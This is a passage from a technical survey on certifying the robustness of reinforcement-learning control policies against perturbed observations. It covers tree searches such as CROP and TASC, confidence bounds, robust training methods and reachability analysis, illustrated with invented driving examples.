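If the reported fractions include the nominal (undisturbed) trajectory, the car must have had at least four actions. Over ten steps, that trajectory has 11 nodes, counting the start. With three actions, the full ten-step tree has 88,573 nodes, so those 11 alone would make up 0.00012 of it, which is more than the reported fraction.

With five actions, the 500-node cap is 0.00004 of the ten-step tree and about 0.00000001 of the 15-step tree, so the cap alone keeps every run below the reported fractions at both horizons, even if an attacker could control the policy completely. With four actions, the cap would still explain the 15-step fraction, but the ten-step fraction would mean that the search visited fewer than 140 nodes.

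The 5% figure is more informative. With five actions, it means that each five-step search visited at most 195 nodes, so none came close to the cap. But a five-step tree with 195 nodes has a branching factor of about 2.6, and with that branching factor a ten-step tree would have about 23,000 nodes. A search may also visit few nodes because it finds a crash early.

The number of capped runs is more informative about the longer horizons than the fractions are. A regular 15-step tree fits into 500 nodes only if b is below about 1.4. Since most runs stayed under the cap, either attackers could rarely change the action or the search found a crash before the tree became large. Distinguishing these explanations requires the node counts and certified bounds for each horizon, and the number of runs that the cap cut short.

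### How larger perturbations and looser bounds enlarge the tree

Raising ε can add actions to a possible-action set but never removes any. In *CROP*, Wu and colleagues note that a larger ε can both let the attacker change the action at more steps and add alternatives at each of those steps. Over five steps, the invented car's tree has 6 nodes when ε is zero, 10 when ε is 5 metres and 13 when ε is 11 metres.

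Loose bounds enlarge the tree in the same way. Suppose a verifier treats every error as if it could be 1.5 times as large. At ε = 5 metres it builds the tree for 7.5 metres, which has 13 nodes instead of 10. From ε = 8 metres upwards the search also reaches a false crash, so the verifier can certify only bounds below 8 metres instead of below 12.

A tighter verifier helps more at long horizons. Suppose a tighter analysis takes five times as long per node but lowers b from 1.5 to 1.3. At 5 steps, it makes the search about three times slower because the tree is already small. At 15 steps, it reduces the number of nodes from 1,312 to 218, which more than offsets the extra time per node.

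For the same policy, starting state, verifier and schedule, a longer horizon can lower the certified bound but never raise it, because it adds states to the tree without removing any. In the invented example, the car can't reach the parked vehicle within three steps even at full speed, so every ε is safe for horizons up to that length. At four steps the limit on ε is 12 metres, and it stays the same for all longer horizons because the car always stops in time when the errors are smaller than that.

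The certified bound may also fall for a purely computational reason. If b is 1.5, a search capped at 500 nodes can finish the ten-step tree but not the 15-step tree. TASC would then return a smaller ε for 15 steps, even if the extra five steps made the policy no easier to crash.

### Merging repeated states

Different action sequences sometimes lead to the same state. A simple tree search would then repeat its analysis of everything that can follow from that state. CROP-LoRE, the reward-certifying search in *CROP*, avoids some of this repetition by storing results for reuse, a standard technique called memoization.

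In a deterministic environment with a policy that uses only the current observation, a state's possible futures don't depend on how the car got there. Once a search has shown that a state is safe for six more steps, the search can skip that state whenever it recurs with six or fewer steps left. To certify reward, the search must also compare the points earned so far. Two routes to the same state at the same step have the same worst future, so only the route with fewer points can produce the minimum return.

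Merging nodes that represent the same state at the same step can greatly reduce the search. For example, if a car on a four-lane road can only move left, move right or stay in its lane, and nothing else depends on its choices, the full tree for 15 steps has 21.5 million nodes. Merging would leave at most 64, one for each combination of lane and step, including the start.

A realistic driving simulator offers fewer opportunities to merge states, because other drivers react to the car and positions and speeds have very many possible values. Two search paths therefore rarely end in exactly the same state. Merging states that are only similar would invalidate the proof, unless one could show that the differences never matter. If the policy receives several recent images at once, those images must also match.

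Different commands sometimes lead to exactly the same state. For example, a car in the leftmost lane can't change to the left, and the Farama Foundation notes that some commands may be unavailable. If the simulator treats an unavailable command as "do nothing", the branches for that command and for "do nothing" lead to the same state, and the search needs to follow only one.

### The running time of CROP-LoRE

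In *CROP*, Wu and colleagues give the running time of their search as

O( H · |S| · (log |S| + |A| · c) )

Here |S| is the number of states the search explores, |A| is the number of actions and c is the time smoothing takes. The O means that the running time grows no faster than this expression, apart from a constant factor. The logarithm comes from keeping the priority queue in order, and the last term comes from averaging the action values over noisy copies of the observation.

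In practice, smoothing takes most of the time. Wu and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies of each state, which took 2 to 9 seconds per state on their graphics processors. At that speed, smoothing just the 200 steps of a nominal trajectory takes 7 to 30 minutes.

Complete searches took from a few hours to four or five days, depending on the size of the tree. In five days, a search can smooth roughly 50,000 to 200,000 states. Over 200 steps, even 200,000 nodes allow a branching factor of only about 1.05, or about one extra branch for every 20 nodes. A complete 200-step search is therefore possible only if the policy is very stable or the search can prune most of the alternatives.

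The formula contains no power of H, but Wu and colleagues point out that |S|, the number of possible states, grows exponentially in the worst case with the number of values that describe a state. Their highway simulator describes five vehicles by their positions and speeds, 20 numbers in all. If each could take just ten values, there would be 10²⁰ possible states. For short horizons the tree is much smaller than that, since five actions over ten steps produce at most 12.2 million nodes.

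Wu and colleagues conclude that the method is unsuitable for large action sets or very long horizons. They suspect that a search that works for any environment must explore every possible state. Knowledge of a particular environment can help. In Pong, for example, the ball's flight between the paddles is predictable, so they suggest compressing those steps. A sound search would still have to work out where an attacker could move the paddle during those steps.

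The horizons in *CROP* reflect how much computation the search needs. *CROP* uses 200 steps for Freeway and Pong, where points are rare, but only ten for Cart Pole and highway driving, where the agent earns rewards much more often. Frequent rewards make a short horizon informative, but they can also make pruning useless. In Cart Pole, an agent that keeps the pole up earns ten points in ten steps. No other branch can reach ten points before its last step, so the search can't drop any branch early.

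### Trading the horizon against the perturbation bound

More computing power extends the horizon only slowly. Visiting ten times as many nodes adds about nine steps at b = 1.3, six at b = 1.5 and three at b = 2. Lowering b helps much more. In the Farama Foundation's highway scenario, the default episode lasts 40 seconds. At one decision per second, searching a full episode takes about 157,000 nodes at b = 1.3, but only 488 at b = 1.1.

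One way to lower b is to certify a smaller ε, so the same computer might be able to certify the policy against small perturbations over 40 steps or larger ones over 10. Which result is more useful depends on how accurate the sensors are and how long a dangerous situation lasts. A designer can also report results for several pairs of ε and horizon.

The order in which a search visits the nodes determines what it can certify if it runs out of time. TASC's depth-first search certifies nothing at the current ε until the tree is complete. A breadth-first search finishes all the nodes at one step before moving on to the next, so if it ran out of time, it would still have certified the current ε over a shorter horizon. With b = 1.5 and a cap of 500 nodes, it could certify the first 12 of 15 steps. But it would have to keep many unfinished branches in memory at once.

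### Confidence over many nodes

Large trees create an additional problem for smoothed policies, because every node adds another chance that a sampling error hides a possible action. Wu and colleagues draw new noise at every node in *CROP*, which makes the errors independent. They put the confidence that no error occurs anywhere at

(1 − α)^N

where α is the allowed chance of error at one node and N is the number of explored states in which an attacker could interfere. Their experiments used α = 5%. With 14 such nodes, the guaranteed confidence is already below 50%. With 100 nodes it is (0.95)^100, or about 0.6%, and the 200 steps of a nominal trajectory alone bring it down to about 0.004%.

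Wu and colleagues argue that the confidence remains meaningful because attackers can usually perturb only a few steps, which keeps N small. But their formal model lets the attacker perturb every observation. Even an attacker limited to a few observations may be able to choose which ones, in which case every node still counts toward N.

A guaranteed confidence of 0.6% is too low for the certificate to count as a proof, but the actual chance that it is correct may be much higher. Hoeffding's inequality, which provides the margin for sampling error, allows for the worst possible distribution of values, so actual errors are probably much rarer than 5%. An error is also harmless if the action it hides leads to nothing worse than the search has already found.

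The remedy is to allow a smaller chance of error at each node. The chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the individual chances, a rule known as the union bound. Allowing 0.05% at each of 100 nodes therefore limits the total to 5% and restores 95% confidence. The price is a wider margin around each estimated value. For m noisy copies and action values between V_min and V_max, the margin is

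Δ = (V_max − V_min) · √( ln(1/α) / (2m) )

Lowering α from 5% to 0.05% raises ln(1/α) from about 3.0 to 7.6, which makes the margin 59% wider. In the earlier smoothing example with σ = 0.1, average values of 0.7 and 0.6 for the two best actions, and 10,000 copies, the radius r₁ falls from 0.010 to 0.008. Keeping the original margin would take about 25,000 copies, or 2.5 times as much computation per node.

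A strict calculation must also count the actions, because the search needs a separate bound on the value of each one. With five actions and 100 nodes, there are 500 bounds, and each may have only a 0.01% chance of error. The margin is then 75% wider than it would be with a 5% chance of error.

The margin grows much more slowly than the tree. With one bound per node, growing the tree from 100 to 10,000 nodes widens the margin from 1.6 times to about twice its original size. The number of nodes is therefore a far greater obstacle than the loss of confidence.

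The 5% is hard to divide among the nodes because their number isn't known in advance, and wider margins can add nodes by making the radii smaller. One solution is to cap the number of nodes and divide the 5% by that cap. Another is to allow the i-th node an error of 5%/(i(i + 1)), since these allowances never add up to more than 5%.

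## Training policies that can be certified against larger perturbations

Extra computing power lets a search look only a few steps further ahead, but training a policy to be harder to mislead can shrink the tree. Training can also raise the certified bound without shrinking the tree, if the policy learns to recover after a wrong action.

The three-step example shows both effects. The car crashes if it keeps its speed (K) twice in a row. An attacker needs 0.03 to cause the first K and 0.04 to cause the second, so the true limit ε* is 0.04. Suppose further training raises one of these thresholds:

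| Change to the policy | ε* | States in the tree at ε = 0.045 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.04 | the tree contains a crash |
| threshold at the start rises from 0.03 to 0.06 | 0.05 | 4 |
| threshold in state K rises from 0.04 to 0.07 | 0.05 | 7 |

Either change raises the limit to 0.05, the error needed to make the car brake once and then keep its speed twice. Raising the threshold at the start keeps the car on its nominal trajectory at 0.045, so the search has nothing else to explore. If the threshold is raised in state K instead, an attacker can still cause the first mistake, but the car then brakes reliably, and the search has to follow the extra branch to prove this.

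A possible-action set can shrink because the policy is harder to mislead or because the verifier's bounds are tighter. Tighter bounds raise the certified bound but not ε*. Wider gaps between Q-values help only if the values' sensitivity to the observation grows more slowly than the gaps. Multiplying every Q-value by ten widens the gaps tenfold but also lets an attacker move each value ten times as far.

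Most training methods aim at the possible-action sets, which a program can compute one observation at a time without simulating what follows.

### Training for smaller possible-action sets

Ordinary adversarial training generates attacks on the network's observations and trains the network to respond correctly to them. This can make a policy more robust without making it easier to verify. In the small invented network from the discussion of verifiers, braking always scores 0.6 and accelerating never scores more than 0.5, but interval bound propagation puts the upper bound for accelerating at 1, which is too high to certify that the network brakes. No attack can make this network accelerate, so there is no error for adversarial training to correct.

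Training on the bounds themselves would lower the upper bound on the score for accelerating. If it reduced the weights behind that score by 45%, the upper bound would fall to 0.55, and the verifier could then exclude the action. The highest score that accelerating can actually receive would also fall, from 0.5 to 0.275. If 0.5 was the correct value, the network would be easier to verify but less accurate.

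RADIAL, the method of Oikarinen and colleagues, trains on such bounds. For Q-learning, it adds a penalty to the usual loss wherever the range of another action b overlaps with the range of the chosen action a. Leaving out a margin that RADIAL also includes, the penalty is

Σ_b max(0, Q(a) − Q(b)) · max(0, upper(b) − lower(a))

Suppose braking normally scores 0.72 and can fall to 0.62, while keeping speed normally scores 0.64 and can rise to 0.70. The ranges overlap by 0.08 and the normal scores differ by 0.08, so the penalty is their product, 0.0064. If keeping speed normally scored 0.71, the same overlap would give a penalty of only 0.0008. RADIAL therefore does little to separate actions that are almost equally good. That makes sense for maximizing reward, but a tree search still has to follow both actions.

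In the TASC paper, Wu and colleagues compare ordinary adversarial training and RADIAL with PSRL-AT and PSRL-Hybrid, two methods designed for policies that first estimate the state from an image. PSRL-AT trains on worst-case bounds for both the state predictor and the policy.

Bounding the predictor during training can remove branches that no attacker could cause. In the earlier example, the box included a gap of 25 metres with a closing speed of 13 metres per second, which no attacker could cause together. If training narrows the ranges to 22–24 metres and 14.5–15.5 metres per second, the gap after one second is at most 9.5 metres. This is below the 10 metres at which the car brakes, so the false branch disappears.

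A narrow box is not enough, because a predictor that gives the same answer for every image has a box of zero width but is useless. Similarly, a policy that always brakes is immune to observation attacks but never reaches its destination. Wu and colleagues therefore measure reward and state-prediction error as well as the certified bound.

In the three highway scenarios, neither standard training nor plain adversarial training produced meaningful certificates. Adversarial training with the PSRL design improved certified safety while keeping the reward high and the state predictions accurate. The policies from plain adversarial training may still have been safe, because loose bounds can also prevent a certificate.

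### Training against an attacker who causes accidents

RADIAL penalises a change of action according to how much reward it would lose. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) instead trains policies against attackers who try to cause safety violations. Its simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots earn reward for moving fast or circling, and incur a safety cost when they exceed a speed limit or leave a permitted area.

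An attack that lowers reward can be a poor test of safety. One standard attack slowed the agents down so much that they stayed away from danger, and in one task it caused fewer safety violations than random noise. Liu and colleagues therefore built a maximum-cost attacker, which looks for the perturbation with the highest expected safety cost, and a maximum-reward attacker. The maximum-reward attacker is dangerous because breaking the rules earns the agent more reward. It leads the agent to speed or cut corners, and someone monitoring only the reward would not notice a problem.

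The table compares policies trained without attacks and policies trained against the maximum-cost attacker. The costs are the highest averages under three attacks.

| Task | Normal reward, trained without attacks | Normal reward, trained under attack | Safety cost, trained without attacks | Safety cost, trained under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, running | 561 | 506 | 184 | 0.02 |
| Drone, running | 346 | 263 | 79 | 13 |
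| Ant robot, running | 703 | 615 | 121 | 5 |
| Car, circling | 447 | 270 | 89 | 9 |
| Drone, circling | 707 | 310 | 29 | 11 |
| Ant robot, circling | 187 | 122 | 81 | 9 |

Training under attack greatly reduced the violations but cost between 10% and 56% of the normal reward.

Liu and colleagues prove that a policy that is safe against the true maximum-cost attacker is safe against every attacker with the same bound. But their program only approximates this attacker, by following gradients through a learned estimate of future cost, and their results show that it misses the worst case. On the ant's running task, the policy trained without attacks had an average cost of 66 under the maximum-cost attack and 121 under the maximum-reward attack, which would be impossible if the first attack maximised cost. The circling drone trained against the maximum-cost attacker had a cost of 0.9 under that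 attack but 11 under the maximum-reward attack. Finding no violations under the approximate attack therefore doesn't certify that a policy is safe. The costs are also averages, and a policy with a low average cost can still have some serious accidents.

Another of their theorems relates the two effects from the start of this section. If an attacker perturbs a single observation, the expected future cost rises by at most

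2Lε · ( p·C + γC / (1 − γ) )

L measures how quickly the policy's action probabilities change with the observation, p is the highest probability that any action leads straight to an unsafe state, and C is the maximum cost of one step. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later costs count for less. A smoother policy lowers L, and a policy that stays farther from unsafe states lowers p. But for γ = 0.99, lowering p from 1 to 0 only reduces the bracket from 100C to 99C, because the formula allows for one wrong action leading to the maximum cost at every later step. A tree search can do better because it simulates what actually happens after the action.

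Some methods estimate those later consequences during training. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, point out that RADIAL treats each state separately, whereas a method called WocaR-RL trains an extra network to estimate the worst-case return. Its training target for a state s and action a is

reward + γ · min Q_worst(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and a′ ranges over the possible-action set there. This is close to the calculation that a reward-certifying tree search performs, but a learned estimate replaces the branches. It can teach a policy to recover from a wrong action but cannot prove that it will.

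### Training for a longer verified horizon

Verification can also guide training over several steps at once. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) train driving and drone controllers and prove that they stay safe for up to 80 steps from any starting state in a given region. They assume that the controller receives correct observations and that a known neural network describes exactly how the environment responds.

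Training starts with a horizon of one step and gradually extends it. At each stage k, the program works as follows:

1. Divide the starting region into cells and use α,β-CROWN to compute a box containing every state that the system could reach from each cell after k steps.
2. Where a box overlaps the unsafe set, train the controller with the usual loss plus a penalty for the overlap.
3. Store the cells whose boxes come close to the unsafe set, and keep training on them in later stages so that the controller doesn't become unsafe at an earlier step.

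For an obstacle between positions a and b, and a vehicle that could be anywhere from l to u, the penalty is

max(0, u − a) · max(0, b − l)

If the obstacle extends from 10 to 12 metres and the vehicle could be anywhere between 8 and 10.5 metres, the penalty is 0.5 × 4 = 2. Training can reduce the penalty by narrowing the vehicle's range of possible positions or by steering the whole range away from the obstacle. The penalty therefore favours safe trajectories, whether or not the action stays the same.

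The calculation gets harder as the horizon grows, because k steps amount to one very deep network. Wu and colleagues divide the horizon into segments and use the box at the end of one segment as the start of the next. If they cannot verify a single controller for the whole starting region, they train more controllers for the remaining parts and choose one based on where the system starts.

| Task | Verified steps | Best of five other methods | Reward | Highest reward of the other methods |
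|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
| Drone in two dimensions, fixed obstacles | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| Drone in two dimensions, moving obstacles | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| Drone in three dimensions | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

These horizons include only steps proved safe from the entire starting region, which makes some of the other methods look weaker than they are. In lane following, one of them was verifiably safe for 80 steps from 99.8% of the region, but for only seven steps from all of it. The policies with the longer proofs earned 44% less reward in lane following, but little or no less in three of the other tasks.

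None of these proofs covers false observations, but a similar curriculum could work with TASC. One could certify a policy over five steps, train it further at the states along any unsafe path the search finds, and then extend the horizon. The training signal would have to be different, because a branch of the tree appears or disappears all at once as the network's weights change, whereas a box moves gradually. A loss such as RADIAL's, applied at the states on the unsafe path, would still provide a gradient.

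### What robustness costs in ordinary performance

The invented car approaching a parked vehicle shows when robustness has to cost something. Its policy brakes if the reading of the gap is below 35 metres. Changing this threshold has the following effects:

| Brakes below | Stops without an attack | Error above which an action on the nominal trajectory can change | ε* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 m | 8 m short | 3 m | 12 m |
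| 38 m | 8 m short | 0 m | 15 m |
| 45 m | 23 m short | 7 m | 22 m |

Raising the threshold from 35 to 38 metres makes the car safer without affecting its normal behaviour. A loss that penalises every change of action caused by observation error would discourage this improvement, because at a gap of 38 metres the slightest error now makes the car brake early, even though braking early there is harmless. Moving the threshold further can raise ε* above 15 metres, but the car then brakes a second earlier even when it is not under attack.

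Whether the cost is avoidable therefore depends partly on ε. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* builds on a theoretical result that if no allowed perturbation changes which action is best, some policy is optimal both with and without an attack. Any loss of normal performance then comes from the training process. The paper measures this loss on four simulated robots, with the worst result from six kinds of attack:

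| Robot | Ordinary training: normal / worst return | Training against the strongest attacker | Bilevel method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Training against the strongest attacker cut normal returns by 32% to 72%. According to the paper, this happens because training improves a policy in small steps, and the strongest attacker makes many intermediate policies perform terribly, so the policy gets stuck at a robust but mediocre solution. The bilevel method combines ordinary training with training against a different attacker that changes the policy's action probabilities as much as possible without directly minimising the return. Compared with ordinary training, its normal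 returns were higher on two robots and 4% and 7% lower on the other two. Much of the performance lost in earlier robust training was therefore avoidable, at least on these tasks.

These worst returns come from attacks, so the true worst cases may be lower. Andam and colleagues tested each agent against 2,328 trained attackers, compared with 30 to 200 in most earlier work, and found that the attack settings that worked best against one defence often failed against another. On HalfCheetah, with the same perturbation bound, their RADIAL agent had a worst return of 4,028, compared with 1,327 in the bilevel study. Their WocaR-RL agent did worse than the bilevel study's, with −89 compared with 2,270. The two groups trained their agents with different code and settings, so the policies differed, and we can't tell from either set of results how a newly trained agent would perform.

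Their own method, Advis, estimates the worst-case return from ordinary training runs by giving more weight to actions that an attacker could make more likely. It had the highest worst return on all three robots they report, but its normal return was 16% to 28% below the highest on each, so the tradeoff between normal and worst return remained.

Another approach changes how the agent uses its Q-values after training. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, study an agent that keeps a list of the true states consistent with its past observations and actions, and takes the action whose worst-case value over that list is highest. On two grid worlds and Cart Pole, most of the robustness came from this decision rule. Collecting training data under attack while keeping the usual learning target gave about the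 same robustness as standard Q-learning.

The rule can be far too cautious. On a grid of 25 cells, where the attacker could misreport the position by one cell, the average return without an attack fell from 7 to −687. In about 70% of those runs, the agent wandered until it reached the limit of 1,000 steps. But on a continuous version of the grid, where the attacker could shift each coordinate by at most a quarter of a cell, performance without an attack hardly changed, and the average return under a strong attack rose from −21 to 2.

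TASC could not certify this agent as it stands, because its actions depend on earlier observations. On the continuous grid, Venkatesh and colleagues also tried a memoryless version that considers every state within ε of the current observation. This version would fit TASC's assumptions, but its average return was −26 under attack and slightly below zero without one, worse than standard Q-learning in both cases.

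## Random environments, continuous actions and many starting states

The tree searches described so far assume that every action has a single outcome, that the policy picks from a short list of actions, and that the car starts in a known state. Many real systems break at least one of these assumptions. Other drivers are unpredictable, a steering wheel can turn to any angle, and a car can come across a parked vehicle at any speed and distance.

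### When an action has several outcomes

TASC's safety proof fails if an action can lead to a state that the simulator did not produce. In the Highway scenario of Wu and colleagues, this can't happen because the other vehicles drive at constant speed.

The simplest remedy is to give every possible outcome its own branch. If no branch enters the unsafe set, the car is safe whatever the attacker does and however the random events turn out. But with 1.3 possible actions per state and two outcomes per action, each state has 2.6 successors, and a 15-step tree grows from 218 nodes to about 2.7 million. The requirement may also be too strict, because if the car can crash through bad luck alone, the policy fails it even at ε = 0.

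A weaker requirement limits the probability of a crash. Let V_k(s) be the highest probability with which an attacker can bring the car from state s into the unsafe set within k steps. It is 1 if s is already unsafe. For any other state, V₀(s) is 0, and for k ≥ 1

V_k(s) = max_{a ∈ A(s, ε)} Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) · V_{k−1}(s′)

Here A(s, ε) is the possible-action set, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The formula takes the maximum over actions because the attacker picks the worst one, and averages over next states because they are random. A program computes the values at the horizon first, then works back to the start.

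This calculation fits the attack model Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, which allows random environments. They define the strongest attacker as one who minimises the expected total reward of a fixed policy. If the only reward is −1 for entering the unsafe set, that attacker maximises the probability of a crash.

In an invented two-step example, a car follows a truck while another vehicle follows the car. The attacker can make the car either brake or keep its speed in every state. If the car brakes at the first step, it always ends up with a large gap to the truck. If it keeps its speed, the truck slows down with probability 0.2, which leaves a small gap, and otherwise the gap is large. A crash can happen only at the second step:

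| State after one step | Crash probability if the car brakes | Crash probability if it keeps its speed | V₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| small gap | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| large gap | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

Braking with a large gap is slightly dangerous because the vehicle behind may react too late. If the attacker makes the car brake at the start, the crash probability is 0.05. If the attacker makes it keep its speed, the probability is

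0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.16

so V₂ at the start is 0.16. Without an attack, this policy brakes first and then keeps its speed, and it never crashes within two steps.

To reach 0.16, the attacker has to watch what the truck does, then make the car keep its speed if the gap is small and brake if it is large. An attacker who had to choose both actions in advance could reach at most 0.12, by making the car keep its speed twice. In a deterministic environment, adapting would gain the attacker nothing. The recursion accounts for such adaptation because it takes a separate maximum in every state.

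V_k(s) never falls as ε grows, so a program can raise ε step by step and stop when the probability of a crash from the starting state exceeds a chosen limit, such as 1%. If the verifier lists an impossible action, the computed probability may be too high but never too low, so the certificate remains valid. The program can't stop at the first crash it finds, because it has to add up the probabilities of all crashes.

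The recursion also needs the probability of each outcome, which a simulator that draws one outcome at random does not provide. Wu and colleagues point out that TASC needs only a simulator, whereas most verification methods for dynamical systems need a complete model or some special structure.

Programs called model checkers perform this kind of calculation. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) combine a trained policy with a model of its environment and pass the result to the model checker Storm. They write the requirement as a formula in a probabilistic logic, such as "the probability of a crash within ten steps is below 1%". Their method covers policies that choose actions at random. Adding an attacker to such a policy would require maximising over perturbations instead of actions, because each perturbation produces a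 set of action probabilities.

*Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (2022) uses a model checker to build attacks. It measures how changing each part of the observation affects a formula of this kind, rather than the reward.

### What a fixed random seed certifies

Simulators usually generate their random events from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same events. Fixing the seed makes the environment deterministic, so a tree search works without changes. But its certificate covers only that one sequence of events. In the truck example, for at least three seeds in four, the truck does not slow down and the vehicle behind reacts in time. With any of these seeds, the search would find no crash, although an attacker can cause one with probability 0.16.

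Certifying many randomly chosen seeds gives a statistical guarantee. If a search certifies the same ε for 299 independent seeds, one can be 95% confident that attacks within ε can cause a crash for at most 1% of all seeds. A real attacker's chance of causing a crash is then also at most 1%. It may be much lower, because the search for each seed assumes an attacker who knows all the random events in advance.

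### Continuous actions

A policy that controls a steering wheel usually outputs a number, such as an angle. Almost any change to the observation changes that number slightly, so the possible-action set is infinite and a tree would need infinitely many branches.

One workaround for continuous actions is to allow only a few output values. Krish and colleagues did this for Dubins Rejoin, a formation-flying task with continuous controls. They trained a version with four rudder settings and four throttle settings, or 16 actions in total, and searched for attacks on it. When they fed the false readings from those attacks to the continuous version, the aircraft came close to the collision distance, but no trial ended in a collision. Krish and colleagues attribute this to the coarse settings, which made the two policies behave differently. They expect finer settings to make the policies more alike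 but the search slower.

This does not show that the continuous policy is safe, because an attack designed for that policy might still succeed. The search had computed the false readings for a different network and for the states the 16-action aircraft passed through. Once the continuous aircraft takes a slightly different action, the next false reading no longer matches its state.

A safety proof for a discretized policy does not show that the original policy is safe either, even if the discretized policy only rounds the output of the same network. Suppose a car reads its distance from the centre of the lane with an error of up to ε, and at each step moves back by half that reading. It starts in the centre and leaves the lane if it is more than 0.7 metres from the centre. The discretized version rounds each move to the nearest whole metre.

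At ε = 0.8 metres, a false reading can cause a first move of at most 0.4 metres, which rounds to zero in the simplified car. The simplified car therefore never moves, and a tree search certifies it for any horizon. An attacker who repeats the same error can push the original car to 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and then 0.75 metres from the centre, so it leaves the lane at the fourth step.

Rounding can also create a violation that the original car avoids. At ε = 1.2 metres, a false reading can cause a move of 0.6 metres, which rounds to a full metre and takes the simplified car out of the lane at once. The original car is safe over a horizon of one step.

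### Many starting states

A tree certifies the policy only from the state at its root. Wu and colleagues write that assuming a known starting state loses no generality, because one can add a dummy state before it. This works if there are only a few possible starting states, since each can have its own branch from the dummy state, but a region of starting states would need infinitely many branches.

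Krish and colleagues instead look for the most vulnerable state by running their minimum-noise search from many starting states. They choose each starting state by Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far. The model predicts the minimum noise for each untried state and the uncertainty of that prediction, and the program then picks a state whose minimum is likely to be lower than any found so far.

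They tested this on ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system. The search runs backwards, so each search starts from a collision at a point on a 500-foot circle around the intruder. On a uniform grid of these points, the lowest noise needed for a collision was 0.63%. Random sampling took more than 200 searches on average to get close to this value, while Bayesian optimization took about 110. However, Bayesian optimization did not reliably find the exact minimum and instead found a state that needs 0.65% noise.

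The statistical model assumes that neighbouring states need similar amounts of noise, but the minimum lies in a region where that amount changes abruptly. A policy with only a few actions naturally produces such changes, because two aircraft a few feet apart can receive different commands and end up in very different places.

Even if the optimization had found 0.63% every time, it would not certify the whole set, because the result would still rest on a sample of states. Krish and colleagues think the true minimum is probably impossible to find if one can run the environment but not inspect its equations. They suggest that reachability analysis, which follows a whole set of states at once, might find it if the equations are available. Bak and Tran used this technique to cover all near-collisions, though they assumed perfect sensors.

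### Moving a whole set of states forward

Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, apply reachability analysis to systems in which a neural network receives observations and controls what happens next. The calculation begins with a box that contains every possible starting state. One step works as follows:

1. Enlarge the box by the largest possible sensor error, so that it contains every observation the network could receive.
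2. Use linear relaxation to enclose each output of the network between two linear functions of the observation that are valid throughout the enlarged box.
3. Insert these functions into the equations of motion to get linear bounds on the next state in terms of the current one.
4. Find the highest and lowest value that each coordinate of the next state can take, allowing for the largest disturbance from the environment. These values form the next box.

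If none of the boxes overlaps the unsafe set, the system is safe when it starts from any state in the first box. The method needs no list of actions, so the network's output may vary continuously. Everett and colleagues assume that sensor errors and disturbances are random, with unknown distributions but known limits. The calculation uses only the limits, so it also covers an attacker who may change each number in the observation by up to ε.

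*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes another way to check safety, by encoding the unsafe set as extra layers after the equations of motion and using a verifier to determine whether any starting state leads to a violation. The paper also notes that methods for several time steps must trade off computation against the tightness of their bounds.

### How the boxes grow

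The lane-keeping car shows why step 3 matters. With ε = 0.8 metres, the original car is between 0.4 metres left and 0.4 metres right of the centre after one step. Its next reading can be off by up to 0.8 metres, so the reading lies between −1.2 and 1.2 metres, and the next move is at most 0.6 metres in either direction. Adding the largest move to the largest distance from the centre gives 1.0 metre.

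But no attacker can cause that combination. When the car is 0.4 metres to the right, the reading can place it at most 0.4 metres to the left, so it moves at most 0.2 metres further right and ends up 0.6 metres from the centre. Bounding the policy and the car's motion together keeps this connection:

| Step | Largest distance from the centre, bounded together | Largest distance from the centre, bounded separately |
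|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 m | 0.40 m |
| 2 | 0.60 m | 1.00 m |
| 3 | 0.70 m | 1.90 m |
| 4 | 0.75 m | 3.25 m |
| 5 | 0.78 m | 5.28 m |

The left-hand values are exact because this policy is linear. The right-hand values grow because each step starts from the whole previous box, including states that cannot occur.

Everett and colleagues found the same effect on a small system with two state variables, position and velocity, over five steps. They compared the area of each computed box with that of the smallest box around sampled states. An error of 34 in the table means that the computed box is 35 times as large:

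| Method | Time | Error |
|---|---|---|
| network and motion bounded separately | 0.023 s | 654,556 |
| bounded together | 0.017 s | 1,590 |
| bounded together, starting box cut into 16 parts | 0.26 s | 34 |
| semidefinite programming, a more precise optimisation method | 43 s | 207 |
| semidefinite programming, starting box cut into 16 parts | 670 s | 12 |

Splitting the starting box into parts helps because the linear bounds fit better over a small region. But the number of parts grows quickly with the number of state variables. Splitting each variable's range into four gives 16 parts for two variables and 4,096 for six.

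Without any cutting, the method is fast even for larger systems. Everett and colleagues took 0.11 seconds to bound the motion of a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, over 12 steps with sensor noise and disturbances. For a model of part of the International Space Station, with 270 state variables, the calculation took about 25 seconds.

Sets of states can sometimes prove safety for an unlimited time. If the lane-keeping car is anywhere within 0.8 metres of the centre and ε is 0.8 metres, it is still within 0.8 metres after the next step, and therefore after every later step. A tree of exact states can prove this only if every path returns to a state already in the tree, which rarely happens in a realistic simulator.

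### When the equations of motion are unknown

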